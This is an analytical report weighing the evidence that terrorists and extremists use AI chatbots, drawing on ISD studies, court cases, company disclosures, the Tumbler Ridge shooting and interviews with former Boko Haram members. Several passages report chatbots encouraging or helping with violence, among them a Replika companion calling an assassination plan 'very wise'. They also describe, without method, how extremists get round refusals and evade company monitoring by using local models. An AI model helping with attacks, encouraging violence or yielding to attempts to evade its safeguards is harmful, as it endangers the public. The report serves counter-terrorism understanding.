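The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that monitors extremism, published the newest count of jihadist AI content in September 2026. Its report, *Generation ‘Slop Jihad’* (2026), covers 150 TikTok videos from 71 accounts, with more than 5.4 million views in total. Over six months, researchers searched for the names of attackers and related hashtags, and watched the results without liking or following anything. After they watched five such videos, TikTok began recommending more. All 71 accounts were gone by 8 September.

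Many of the videos put terrorists into popular AI templates, so that a suicide bomber appears in a football crowd or gunmen dance in unison. Others turn official propaganda into cartoons. ISD found that the makers included committed supporters of Islamic State and al-Qaeda, but also fans of mass killers and trolls who mainly wanted attention, so the 71 accounts were not all run by jihadists. The videos glorify past attacks more than they call for new ones.

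Islamic State supporters can reach large audiences without AI. *Coordinating Through Chaos* (Ayad, 2026), also for ISD, examined 500 accounts, channels and websites over a month in December 2025 and January 2026. It mentions AI only briefly, as something supporters have tried for audio, newscasts and videos of dead preachers. One Bengali-language Facebook account got 359,000 views in a month from eight clips of official Islamic State videos. That is about 45,000 views per clip, compared with an average of 36,000 for the AI videos on TikTok. The comparison is rough, since the platforms differ and Ayad chose a successful account as an example, but it gives no reason to think that AI draws the audience.

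The clearest recent numbers on the far right concern antisemitism. CyberWell, a nonprofit that monitors antisemitism online, collected 307 AI-generated antisemitic posts from January 2025 to February 2026. PPC Land's *AI-generated antisemitism hit 30 million views as platforms fall behind* puts their combined views at 30 million across five platforms. The makers used well-known picture and video generators and the song generator Suno. However, CyberWell selected the posts for their content, and not all antisemites are on the far right.

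AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts* identified 354 TikTok accounts that had published over 43,000 posts, nearly all made with AI, and collected 4.5 billion views. Some of the posts were racist or antisemitic, but the accounts also posted sexualised images and fake medical advice, so these figures don't measure extremism.

Openly hateful posts may come from people with no stake in the cause. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found that a Pakistani creator ran Britain Today, a Facebook page with 192,000 followers whose memes called for the deportation of all Muslims from the UK. A spokesperson for London's mayor, a frequent target, blamed an "outrage economy" in which people profit from such material.

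In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke found little evidence that AI had enlarged Islamic State's audience, helped it recruit or led more people to violence. They add that even a handful of extra recruits could have deadly results. That is true, but it applies equally to other tools that improve propaganda, such as better video cameras.

### What extremists tell one another about AI

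Six days after ChatGPT's release in 2022, a regular user of Islamic State's Rocket.Chat server claimed to have asked the chatbot how best to establish a caliphate, according to CREST's *Technology evolves the tactics*.

Extremist outlets then began to offer organised advice, and much of the earliest was about privacy. In August 2023 an unofficial pro-Islamic State technology outlet published an article on using ChatGPT safely. ADF Magazine reports that an al-Qaeda-linked media group announced an AI workshop in February 2024. Another al-Qaeda-linked outlet released a guide to chatbots that year. These examples show that training was offered, but not how many people took part or what they learned. Interviews with Boko Haram militants suggest that some training also happens out of sight of online monitors.

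The best-known guidance appeared in June 2025 in *Voice of Khorasan*, an English-language magazine published by Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The article called learning about AI a religious duty for every Muslim. The publisher soon withdrew that claim, reportedly because other jihadists had mocked it, but left the rest in circulation. The magazine also warned readers not to give chatbots names or files, according to Newser's *ISIS affiliate pushes recruits to embrace AI*.

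Broekaert and Clarke judged the magazine's understanding of AI shallow. One passage urged readers to adopt AI, and a detection program classed it as entirely AI-generated. The suggested uses included thinking up ideas for a modest-fashion business. The magazine didn't discuss using AI to plan attacks. Its publishers may have left that out out of caution, or they may have had nothing useful to say.

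Supporters do discuss planning in their chatrooms. On the Rocket.Chat server, Broekaert and Clarke saw people trying chatbots for help with explosives and for code to use in cyber attacks. In another discussion, participants suggested that a chatbot could write software for a drone, but they didn't post any working code. The researchers couldn't tell whether anyone had succeeded in private. They concluded that serious discussion of operations was more common than demonstrated ability to carry them out.

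This is some of the most relevant evidence outside government for McCallum's claim, because it shows Islamic State supporters seeking the kind of help he described. It is weak evidence about any individual, because people in chatrooms may be boasting or joking, and a few may be informants.

The same chatrooms contain plenty of advice that doesn't come from AI. Ayad found channels on two encrypted messaging services that shared attack-planning material and lessons from earlier attacks. In March 2025 a pro-Islamic State account released a video in which an AI-generated figure gave bomb-making instructions, according to CREST. The instructions themselves may not have come from AI, since extremists were sharing bomb-making manuals long before chatbots existed.

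Neves (2026) writes in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* that extremists are becoming more organised in their use of AI. Analysts at Moonshot, a company that monitors online threats, found jihadist Telegram channels devoted to teaching people how to use AI. They also found people in violent online networks advertising AI tools for harassment and extortion. But Neves thinks extremists remain well behind cybercriminals, and he emphasises the danger that people who belong to both groups will pass on what they know.

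Moonshot saw sovereign citizens, who believe that ordinary laws don't bind them, trading prompts, working together to get the answers they wanted from chatbots and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. A chatbot promoted in the same circles offers legal advice. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) attributes the behaviour only to "extremist actors". This makes the finding sound more alarming, because most readers of an article about al-Qaeda and bombs will picture something more dangerous than people sharing a subscription for help with legal disputes.

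DW also quotes Moustafa Ayad of ISD as saying that a "dedicated set" of jihadists is trying to get around chatbots' safeguards and use the chatbots for operational planning, though he gives no number. This fits what Broekaert and Clarke saw, and both accounts suggest that these jihadists are a small part of a movement that mostly uses AI for propaganda.

### What AI companies publish

AI companies could in principle answer questions that chatroom monitoring can't, such as how often people ask for help with an attack and what the chatbot replies. But their public reports mostly concern other kinds of misuse. Neves found that the reports focused on cybercriminals and hardly covered their links to extremists.

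OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) includes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) lists other banned accounts, including some linked to Chinese law enforcement and to a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. Neves describes a criminal group that got past the safeguards on Microsoft's AI service and sold access to people who wanted sexual images of celebrities. None of these cases is about terrorism.

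The lack of terrorism cases in these reports is poor evidence that the companies have none. Terrorists may be a tiny fraction of the people who misuse chatbots. Scams and influence campaigns also run through networks of accounts that a company can describe without endangering an investigation, whereas a terrorism case may consist of one teenager's conversations, which the police want kept quiet.

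The totals for banned accounts are even less informative. Anthropic (2026), the company behind Claude, reported banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, after reporting 1.45 million for the previous six months. The company can ban people for breaking any of its terms, including the rules on which countries may use Claude, so the totals don't show how many of those users were extremists. The almost eightfold rise could reflect better detection, more users or a campaign against fake accounts.

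OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the company received 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. The requests could concern any crime, so terrorism can account for only some of them. The figures exclude cases in which OpenAI itself decides to contact the police.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

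OpenAI's rules on alerting the police became a public issue after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The German broadcaster DW reports that on 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

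The attack is not known to have been terrorism. News reports call it a mass shooting, and OpenAI refers to "violent activities" but never to terrorism in its letter to the Canadian government. The attack is included here because it revealed details of OpenAI's procedures, which would apply equally to a terrorist.

In that letter, O’Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote that an automated system flagged Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 and that staff then reviewed it. They banned her but did not tell the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the shooting, as the force confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

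Her ChatGPT prompts are not public. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) refers to unspecified uses that raised concern about possible violent intentions. Nobody outside the investigation can tell whether ChatGPT helped her prepare, so the case can't be counted as an example of AI-assisted attack planning.

The dispute is about whether OpenAI should have called the police in June. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by Edelson, a law firm that is highly critical of the company, says that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to alert the authorities. OpenAI required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" before making a referral, and argued that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. That is a reasonable worry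 for a company with hundreds of millions of users, most of whom will never act on a violent remark. But the privacy argument was much weaker once trained staff were so troubled by this account that some wanted to call the police.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". By July 2026 the province was planning to sue the company.

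OpenAI had begun loosening its criteria before the letter. Reviewers can now refer someone who may pose an imminent risk even if the conversation doesn't mention a target, a weapon or a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the June 2025 account if it found it today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. After the attack, OpenAI had discovered that Van Rootselaar had used a second account, which its systems had missed, so a ban may only stop the company from seeing what someone does.

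If OpenAI also applies the new criteria in Britain, British authorities will probably hear about more people who discuss violence with a chatbot. Like MI5's better search tools, that could raise the number of known cases even if terrorists aren't using AI more.

OpenAI is also trying to reach some people before the police need to get involved. In April 2026 the start-up Throughline announced a service that would connect ChatGPT users who show signs of radicalisation with support from people and chatbots. Broekaert and Clarke suggest that Tumbler Ridge may have prompted the service.

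### What monitors and companies miss

Even thorough monitoring mostly finds what extremists choose to make public. Ayad looked only at publicly accessible accounts, channels and websites, and stopped at 500, which he thought was a fraction of the network. A person who had never joined a channel but had privately asked a chatbot for help wouldn't have appeared in his sample. Varga (2026) argues in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* that watching the channels extremists run may no longer be enough.

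The company that runs the chatbot could see a private request like that, and some Islamic State supporters know it. In messages that Broekaert and Clarke had collected by April 2026, one user recommended chatbots that run on a person's own computer because companies such as OpenAI "may report you to the feds". These open-weight models are often weaker than the best commercial ones, but the researchers think they are good enough for many tasks a terrorist might have in mind. As more people follow that advice, the companies' records will increasingly be limited to people who still use commercial chatbots.

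Broekaert and Clarke say few plots have been documented because outsiders have a limited view. They may be right, but the number would also be low if few terrorists had found chatbots useful.

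## Police and court records of attackers who used AI

Researchers who watch a chatroom rarely learn whether someone who asked about explosives went on to use them. If that person is caught or dies, police and prosecutors can sometimes find out from their phone. Even then, a chat log can show that the person asked a question but not whether the answer made a difference.

Some of the best-known cases aren't terrorism. British law defines terrorism, roughly, as serious violence, or the threat of it, meant both to influence a government or intimidate the public and to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. Killing to become famous doesn't meet that definition, even if many people die.

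| Case | Terrorism? | Stage at which AI was used | Source of the AI claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsor Castle, December 2021 | Political motive, but charged as treason | Intent | Evidence in court | Nine-year sentence |
| Las Vegas hotel, January 2025 | No, a suicide according to the FBI | Weapon | Police | Attacker died, seven people slightly hurt |
| Palm Springs clinic, May 2025 | Yes, according to the FBI | Weapon | Federal complaint | Bomber died, four people hurt |
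| Pirkkala school, Finland, May 2025 | Investigated as attempted murder | Planning and publicity | Court records | Three pupils hurt |
| Red Fort, Delhi, November 2025 | Yes, al-Qaeda offshoot | Weapon, perhaps not the one used | Indian chargesheet | Bomber and 11 others died |
| Two Singapore teenagers, 2024 and 2025 | Yes, one Islamist and one far-right | Publicity; weapon | Security agency | Detained without trial |
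| Montreal, August 2026 | Suspected | Planning, no details | Police | Arrested before any attack |

### Encouragement at Windsor Castle

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, got into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer he was there to kill the Queen. He wanted revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919, when troops under a British officer shot hundreds of Indians. In the weeks before, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages, many of them sexual, with Sarai, an AI companion he had created on the Replika app. When he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it replied that this was "very wise".

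The chatbot, Sarai, didn't plan the attack. Chail picked the target himself. Prosecutors said he had applied for jobs with the armed forces and the Ministry of Defence police earlier that year to get close to the royal family, so he had the idea before he started using the chatbot. The messages may have strengthened his resolve, but he was also lonely and becoming psychotic, and no court could determine what he would have done without them. In October 2023 a judge at the Old Bailey sentenced him to nine years, to begin in a secure hospital.

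Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, pointed to the popularity of sex chatbots and warned that "terrorist chatbots could provide a new radicalisation dynamic", as quoted by GNET. Chail's case partly supports his warning, but Replika is a commercial product that agrees with its users about most things, and nobody had built Sarai to promote a cause. The case is poor evidence for McCallum's statement, which was about reconnaissance and attack methods.

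### Two explosions in the United States

Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Army special forces soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025. He shot himself just before the explosion. Six days later the local sheriff, Kevin McMahill, said Livelsberger had used ChatGPT to prepare, and police released some of his questions, including several about explosives. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings against illegal activity.

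OpenAI has an interest in that account, but it is plausible. Livelsberger also had years of military training, so he probably had less to learn from a chatbot than most people. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, nevertheless uses the explosion as its example of chatbots helping with "mass casualty events", although only Livelsberger died.

The case in Palm Springs, California, is closer to what MI5 described, because the FBI called it terrorism. On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus, aged 25, died when he set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic there. He believed people shouldn't be born without their consent. US prosecutors then charged Daniel Park with supplying him with chemicals. In their complaint, they described records from an AI chat program showing that Bartkus had looked for information about making explosives.

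The evidence shows that Bartkus consulted a chatbot about the general kind of weapon he later built, but not how much he relied on the answers. The complaint also alleged that he and Park had experimented with explosives together, which would mean he had human help too. No jury weighed any of this, because Park died in custody in June 2025.

My Privacy Blog's *The Dark Side of Conversational AI* (2025), like some news reports, says both men used the chatbot, but the records in the complaint were Bartkus's. The post also treats the Las Vegas and Palm Springs attacks as major examples of a single new threat, although only the Palm Springs attack was terrorism.

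### The Red Fort bombing

The deadliest terrorist attack in which investigators have alleged chatbot use took place in Delhi on 10 November 2025. Umar un Nabi, a Kashmiri doctor, detonated a bomb in a second-hand car near the Red Fort, killing himself and 11 others and injuring 29, according to The Week (2026). India's National Investigation Agency filed a 7,500-page chargesheet in May 2026, attributing the attack to a revived group linked to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch.

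The alleged ChatGPT user was another member of the group, Jasir Bilal Wani, whom the chargesheet calls its "in-house engineer". Deccan Chronicle's *NIA: Red Fort Terror Module Used AI To Make IEDs* reports that he allegedly used YouTube and ChatGPT to research rockets and improvised bombs, then tested rocket devices in a forest with other suspects. A co-accused gave him two drones to adapt for attacks on security installations, according to Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026).

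This is much stronger evidence than a chatroom boast. If the allegations are true, a member of an organised terrorist group asked a commercial chatbot for help with weapons, then built and tested some. But Nabi attacked with a car bomb, and these accounts connect the ChatGPT research mainly to the rockets. The reports don't establish whether anything Wani learned also helped with the car bomb, and they don't distinguish what he learned from ChatGPT from what he learned from YouTube or his own trials.

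Research played little part in Nabi's other decisions. The Week reports that he chose the Red Fort because it symbolises the Indian state, that the group had not set a date, and that he allegedly panicked after police arrested several associates.

*AI Misused for Terror Engineering in Delhi Red Fort Blast* (2026), an entry in an incident database run by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, goes much further. It states that the misuse of ChatGPT "directly contributed" to the deadly explosion. An AI program wrote the entry's summary, and the page warns readers not to treat it as the OECD's official view. Small Wars Journal makes a weaker claim, describing the chatbot queries as part of a plot that killed 11 people, but it gives the wrong year for the attack.

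### Teenagers in Finland, Canada and Singapore

Three days after the Palm Springs bombing, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, southern Finland. All three survived. DW reported that he had written a manifesto with ChatGPT's help. Finnish court records show that he had also used it to research a stabbing attack, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks*, which cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

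The boy used a chatbot to research his attack and to produce a manifesto explaining himself. The chatbot's contribution to the manifesto is easier to assess, because a reader can compare the text with what he asked for. Its contribution to the research is less clear, since he might have found the same material with a search engine.

Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack inspired by an extremist ideology. They alleged that the teenager had used AI in what they called the "potential planning" of an attack, as reported in *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), a paper from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague. Their statement is almost as guarded as McCallum's, but it comes from a named force and concerns one arrest, so a trial may eventually provide the details.

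Singapore's Internal Security Department publishes more about its suspects than MI5 does. In 2025 it described a 17-year-old Islamic State supporter who had used a chatbot to write a pledge of allegiance to the group. Another 17-year-old, a far-right extremist who wanted to attack mosques, had asked a chatbot how to make ammunition. Only the request about ammunition is the sort of thing McCallum meant by attack methodology.

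Both teenagers were detained under Singapore's Internal Security Act, which allows detention without trial. The department's account is useful because it gives their ages, their ideologies and the purpose of their queries, which McCallum left out. But no defence lawyer has challenged the account in open court, so it deserves less weight than a conviction tested at trial.

### How British law would treat a chatbot record

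A British suspect who used a chatbot to prepare an attack could face either of two charges. One is preparing for terrorism, under section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006. Prosecutors must prove that the person intended to commit an act of terrorism, or to help someone else commit one, and did something to prepare for it. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

Almost any conduct can count as preparing a terrorist attack if the intention is there. In August 2025 Mohammed Asim Bashir drove Jihad Al-Shamie to a Ministry of Defence site near Swindon so they could study it for an attack. Nobody detected them, and less than two months later Al-Shamie attacked a Manchester synagogue. *Rex v Mohammed Asim Bashir* (2026), from the Crown Court at Manchester, treats the drive as the act of preparation because the two men shared the intention to attack. Bashir pleaded guilty and received a life sentence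 with a minimum of 17 years. The evidence included CCTV footage, messages and voice notes, according to *Jonathan Polnay KC prosecuted terrorism sentencing at Manchester Crown Court*, a page published by the prosecutor's chambers, QEB Hollis Whiteman.

If driving to a site can count as preparation, asking a chatbot about it can too. The suspect could still be guilty if the chatbot refused to answer, since section 5 doesn't require the preparation to succeed. The chat log could also help prove intention if he told the chatbot what he planned to do.

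A suspect confronted with his chatbot log might say he was writing a story. Jordan Richardson made a similar claim at Leeds Crown Court, saying his online messages were fantasy role-play, but the jury convicted him of preparing acts of terrorism. Police had found a combat knife and a crossbow at his home, according to Black Country Radio's *Jordan Richardson Anglo jihadi who was planning terror attack on shopping centre*. A suspect with a chat log and no weapon would have a better chance of being believed, particularly as people use chatbots to write fiction.

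The other charge is under section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, which covers information "of a kind likely to be useful" to a terrorist. It is an offence to collect or record such information, to possess a document containing it, or to view one online. The maximum sentence is 15 years. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the person planned an attack, but a reasonable excuse, such as journalism or academic research, is a defence.

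Section 58 depends more on the chatbot's answer. Saved instructions for a weapon would probably count as a record, just as a downloaded manual does. If the chatbot refused, there might be no useful information to possess. The House of Lords held in 2009 that the offence does not cover everyday facts that a terrorist happens to want, such as a train timetable. Much of what a chatbot could offer for reconnaissance is everyday information like this, so prosecutors would usually have to use section 5 and prove intention.

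The gap between the two offences can be large. McKenzie Morgan, a teenager who admired the man who murdered three girls in Southport, told a psychiatric nurse that he wanted to hurt people and had researched bombs and poison. He had looked up a children's playground and a dance club and twice tried to buy a knife, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *McKenzie Morgan Sentencing Remarks* (2026). But he was convicted under section 58 and received 14 months' detention. Black Country Radio's *Teenager inspired by Southport killer who planned attack on Oasis concert sentenced* reports that he told police he didn't intend to act on his thoughts.

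Section 58 also applies whether or not the material matches the suspect's ideology. Sofija Vinogradova, a self-declared National Socialist, pleaded guilty over an Islamic State bomb-making video and a document about weapons and poisons. The Metropolitan Police's *Young couple jailed for attempting to buy firearm and discussing mass shootings* (2026) reports that she also admitted trying to buy a pistol with her boyfriend, and received six and a half years in total. A chatbot's instructions could fall under the section without containing any extremist message.

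### A British plot built on searches

British terrorism judgments based on chatbot records are hard to find. Some may exist in cases that attracted little publicity, and other cases may still be awaiting trial. The case of Muhammad Billal, a young Islamic State supporter from Lancashire, shows how the courts handle the same behaviour when the defendant used a search engine and a phone instead of a chatbot.

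The Central Criminal Court's *Rex v Muhammad Billal* (2026) sets out Billal's searches almost day by day. In 2024 he looked up weapons, shooting ranges, military bases and crowded places, and repeatedly opened an Islamic State magazine with advice on attacks. He then paid a Bitcoin deposit for a gun. The judge said this "was not mere curiosity" and counted his online reconnaissance as part of the preparation. Billal pleaded guilty to two section 5 offences and four under section 58. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Man from Lancashire who attempted to travel to Somalia to join ISIS* (2026) reports that his sentence was 13 and a half years in prison and five more on licence.

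McCallum would presumably say that someone like Billal was trying to improve his reconnaissance. If Billal had typed the same questions into a chatbot, his case would have counted as AI-assisted attack planning, even though the targets, magazine and attempted gun purchase would have been the same. The searches mattered to the court because of the other evidence, and chat logs would have to be read alongside such evidence too.

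Billal also had help from two contacts on an encrypted app, which a chatbot couldn't fully replace. After cancelling the gun order, he decided to join Islamic State in Somalia, and the contacts coached him on the journey. One questioned him about his commitment and paid for his visa. Police stopped him at Manchester Airport in November 2024.

Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that chatbots are now taking on work that "virtual planners" used to do. These planners sit in conflict zones and guide attackers online. A chatbot can answer a recruit's questions about visas, but it can't vouch for him to an armed group or meet him when he lands.

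Court evidence also arrives slowly. Courts sentenced Billal 19 months after police stopped him, and Vinogradova and her boyfriend 27 months after police arrested them. Someone MI5 caught using a chatbot in early 2026 might not be sentenced until 2028. Even then, a conviction could confirm McCallum's statement without showing whether the chatbot made the person any more capable of carrying out an attack.

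### The tally of 30 cases and 70 deaths

The most often quoted figures for AI-assisted attacks come from Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that helps technology companies and governments deal with terrorist material online. In a press release on 1 July 2026, *AI Terrorism Blind Spot*, it said its incident tracker held more than 30 public cases in which AI had "acted as an operational assistant". The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were "linked to more than 70 deaths". The group also used the press release to launch its own test of chatbots.

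The press release counts cases of "terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence", which would include a school shooting with no political motive. In *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), the organisation's director, Adam Hadley, repeats the totals but describes the cases only as real plots or attacks. Readers of a counter-terrorism journal could easily take all 30 to be terrorism.

Neither text lists the cases or defines "operational assistant". A narrow definition might require a chatbot to have answered a question about a weapon or target, while a broad one could include cases where it refused to answer or only edited a manifesto. The count of 11 tools suggests that attackers don't rely on one company's product, but it doesn't show how many of those tools provided anything useful.

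The definition matters even more for the death count, because a few attacks could account for much of the total. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) connects Tech Against Terrorism's findings with the Red Fort bombing, in which Nabi killed 11 people, so the tally probably includes it. The Tumbler Ridge shooter, whose ChatGPT account OpenAI had banned, killed eight. If the tally includes both attacks, they account for more than a quarter of the 70 deaths, although the ChatGPT research in the Red Fort case mainly concerned other weapons and the Tumbler Ridge prompts are secret.

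A looser definition would add another 14. On New Year's Day 2025 an Islamic State supporter drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans, having used smart glasses for reconnaissance, according to Broekaert and Clarke. The Middle East Media Research Institute, which monitors jihadists, counts the attack as an AI-related incident, according to The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025). Smart glasses may contain an AI assistant, but a person can film a street without using it. It isn't clear from Tech Against Terrorism's press release whether it also counts New Orleans.

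Even a perfect list of attackers who used AI wouldn't show how many deaths AI caused. Estimating that would require working out how many people would have died without the chatbot. The chatbot could account for all the deaths in an attack if it made an otherwise useless bomb work, or none if the attacker would have done the same thing anyway. It could even have reduced the number of deaths if its bad advice spoiled the attack. A similar tally of attackers who used Google Maps would be linked to far more than 70 deaths, but it wouldn't measure how many deaths Google Maps caused.

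The true number of plotters who have asked a chatbot for help is probably well above 30, even if the number for whom it mattered is much smaller. Hadley points out that arrests and prosecutions lag behind events and include only cases that led to a charge. Police may also find a chatbot conversation and never mention it because they have stronger evidence.

ICCT's count is narrower and easier to interpret. It covers Europe and North America and excludes people who used AI only for propaganda. Its researchers found at least 11 terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI between the start of 2025 and late October 2026. Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, kept their own database and saw a "notable rise" that year. Plotters used AI to learn about weapons and security, refine their tactics, and make pictures of the planned attack. Part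 of that rise probably reflects the wider use of chatbots.

Eleven plots in nearly two years is a small number beside the overall caseload. European Union member states alone reported 45 terrorist attacks and 486 terrorism-related arrests in 2025, according to Europol's *EU TE-SAT 2026* (2026). The share of plots that involved AI can't be calculated from these figures, because many of the arrests were unrelated to a plot and police don't routinely announce whether a suspect used a chatbot. Europol found that most attacks and plots involved lone actors or small cells using relatively simple methods, which is similar to MI5's caseload.

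## Field evidence from armed groups: Boko Haram's chatbots and terrorist drones

The fullest public account of terrorists using chatbots comes from north-east Nigeria. Former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram told Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, that the group had used commercial chatbots to improve its bombs, plan raids and work out afterwards what had gone wrong. Some described scenes that nobody monitoring a chatroom from abroad could have observed. But they spoke from memory, and they had belonged to an army that holds territory, whereas MI5 mostly investigates individuals and small groups.

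### Juelich's interviews

Boko Haram emerged in the early 2000s, and Nigeria has faced an insurgency since 2009. The conflict has killed about 43,000 people and displaced 3.1 million, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. The group has two rival factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with Islamic State, and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS).

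Juelich's paper, *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, came out on 10 July 2026 and takes its title from a former commander's remark. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of both factions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. That is about two interviews per person, which would have given her some chance to check whether a story changed. In France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), she says she could do the work because she had studied the group for almost a decade, and that getting people to talk still took "a lot of trust building". Other researchers would therefore find the study hard to repeat.

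News reports disagree about when the interviews took place. Juelich's own article, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), dates them to summer 2025 and early 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts most of them in 2023 and 2024, probably a confusion with the dates of the events they covered. According to *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, an AFP report published by eNCA, the testimony is about 2023 and 2024, and only one person could speak about AI use as recently as 2025. So most of the witnesses were recalling events at least several months old, and chatbots that their developers have since replaced.

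Before the study, researchers had mostly relied on traces that jihadists left online. GNET described the use of AI by terrorist groups in Africa as "emerging, with little sophistication". Juelich told AFP that adoption had been "much faster, more extensive and more systematic than we thought".

### Training and AI units

Former ISWAP members said that foreign operatives came to teach them between 2023 and 2025. One former commander recalled that "the white guys" gathered senior people in a room and used a projector to show them how a chatbot worked, and that this was the first time he had seen OpenAI's logo (Chow, 2026, *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*). One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The trainers also supplied laptops, set up accounts and helped members who later got stuck.

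The witnesses repeatedly identified the trainers as being from Islamic State, while Chow calls them only "likely" members of its network. Former JAS members said their faction had also received training, but through different jihadist contacts.

Both factions then created specialist AI units. ASIS International gives their size as five to 20 people. In Dominican Republic Post's *‘Just ask Grok’* (2026), a repost of an Al Jazeera article, a former JAS commander describes a unit of 23 in a solar-powered room. Its members included engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers. They asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek questions, turned the answers into advice for commanders, and trained others.

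Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools. They passed questions up to a commander or a member of the unit and got answers back the same way. Small Wars Journal reports that the leaders restricted access to keep control. The arrangement also means the group would keep its ability to use AI if any one member died or defected. The drawback for researchers is that a fighter outside the unit would have known about the AI mainly from what his superiors told him.

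### What the fighters asked for

Former members said they used chatbots at every stage of an operation. Beforehand, they asked about captured military equipment they didn't recognise, weapons that had stopped working and ways to improve explosives. Bomb-makers often kept a laptop beside them and consulted the chatbot whenever they had a problem. A former JAS commander told Juelich that AI's advice on chemicals had made explosions "heavier". Other witnesses described asking for tactical advice during a fight and a review afterwards.

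One fighter gave an example of such a review. He said his side had sent 200 men into an attack and lost 60, then learned with AI's help that sending 20 was sometimes better. The chatbot may have suggested this, but a commander who has just lost 60 men has good reason to consider smaller attacks anyway. Armed groups also learn from one another and from their own veterans. The fighter's story shows that the group consulted AI about tactics, but it is much weaker evidence that the group would have kept sending 200 men without AI.

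Juelich told the Washington Examiner, for *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), that the group treated AI as an "operational assistant" for whatever problem came up. Many of these problems were ordinary, such as logistics and repairs. She told AFP that jihadists had long been able to learn from the internet and experienced commanders, but that AI added step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions. This difference matters because a manual can't adapt when the reader's device doesn't match the picture.

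### The defensive trench

In the study's best-known episode, fighters on motorcycles attacked a military base but couldn't get past the trench around it, according to The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle*. Some of them had seen motorcycles jump over bridges in a film. They described their problem to a chatbot, which gave them steps to follow. Mechanics then modified the motorcycles, and the riders practised. "The next time we attacked, we could jump," a former ISWAP member told Juelich.

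Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Another former member told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," but these riders died even though the group had the AI's advice.

If the witness is right, the group acted on the chatbot's answer and eventually did something it had failed to do before. That is more than McCallum claimed about the people MI5 caught. But the idea came from a film, the mechanics already knew how to work on motorcycles, and stunt riders were jumping them long before chatbots existed. The chatbot may have saved the group time or given it the confidence to try. Better advice might have kept some of the 18 alive or persuaded the leaders to give up the plan.

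A question about jumping a motorcycle over a gap looks innocent, as many reconnaissance questions do, and a chatbot has no obvious reason to refuse it. Juelich accepts this, but she told AFP that explosives were different, and that in that case "safeguards should kick in, and they haven't".

### Refusals and the companies' replies

According to former members, chatbots sometimes refused questions about weapons, explosives and attack planning, but people with enough training often got round the refusals. One former ISWAP commander said, "There is nothing we haven't received an answer on." He may have meant that the group eventually got an answer each time, or he may have been boasting. The answers may also have been wrong.

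According to Aleke's *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks*, OpenAI told The New York Times that this kind of use broke its policies, while Google and Anthropic said they had built their models to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI also told the Washington Examiner that it can disable accounts, block related ones and work with the police. Anthropic told the Examiner that it has teams looking for dangerous activity, and that "no single company can counter these threats alone".

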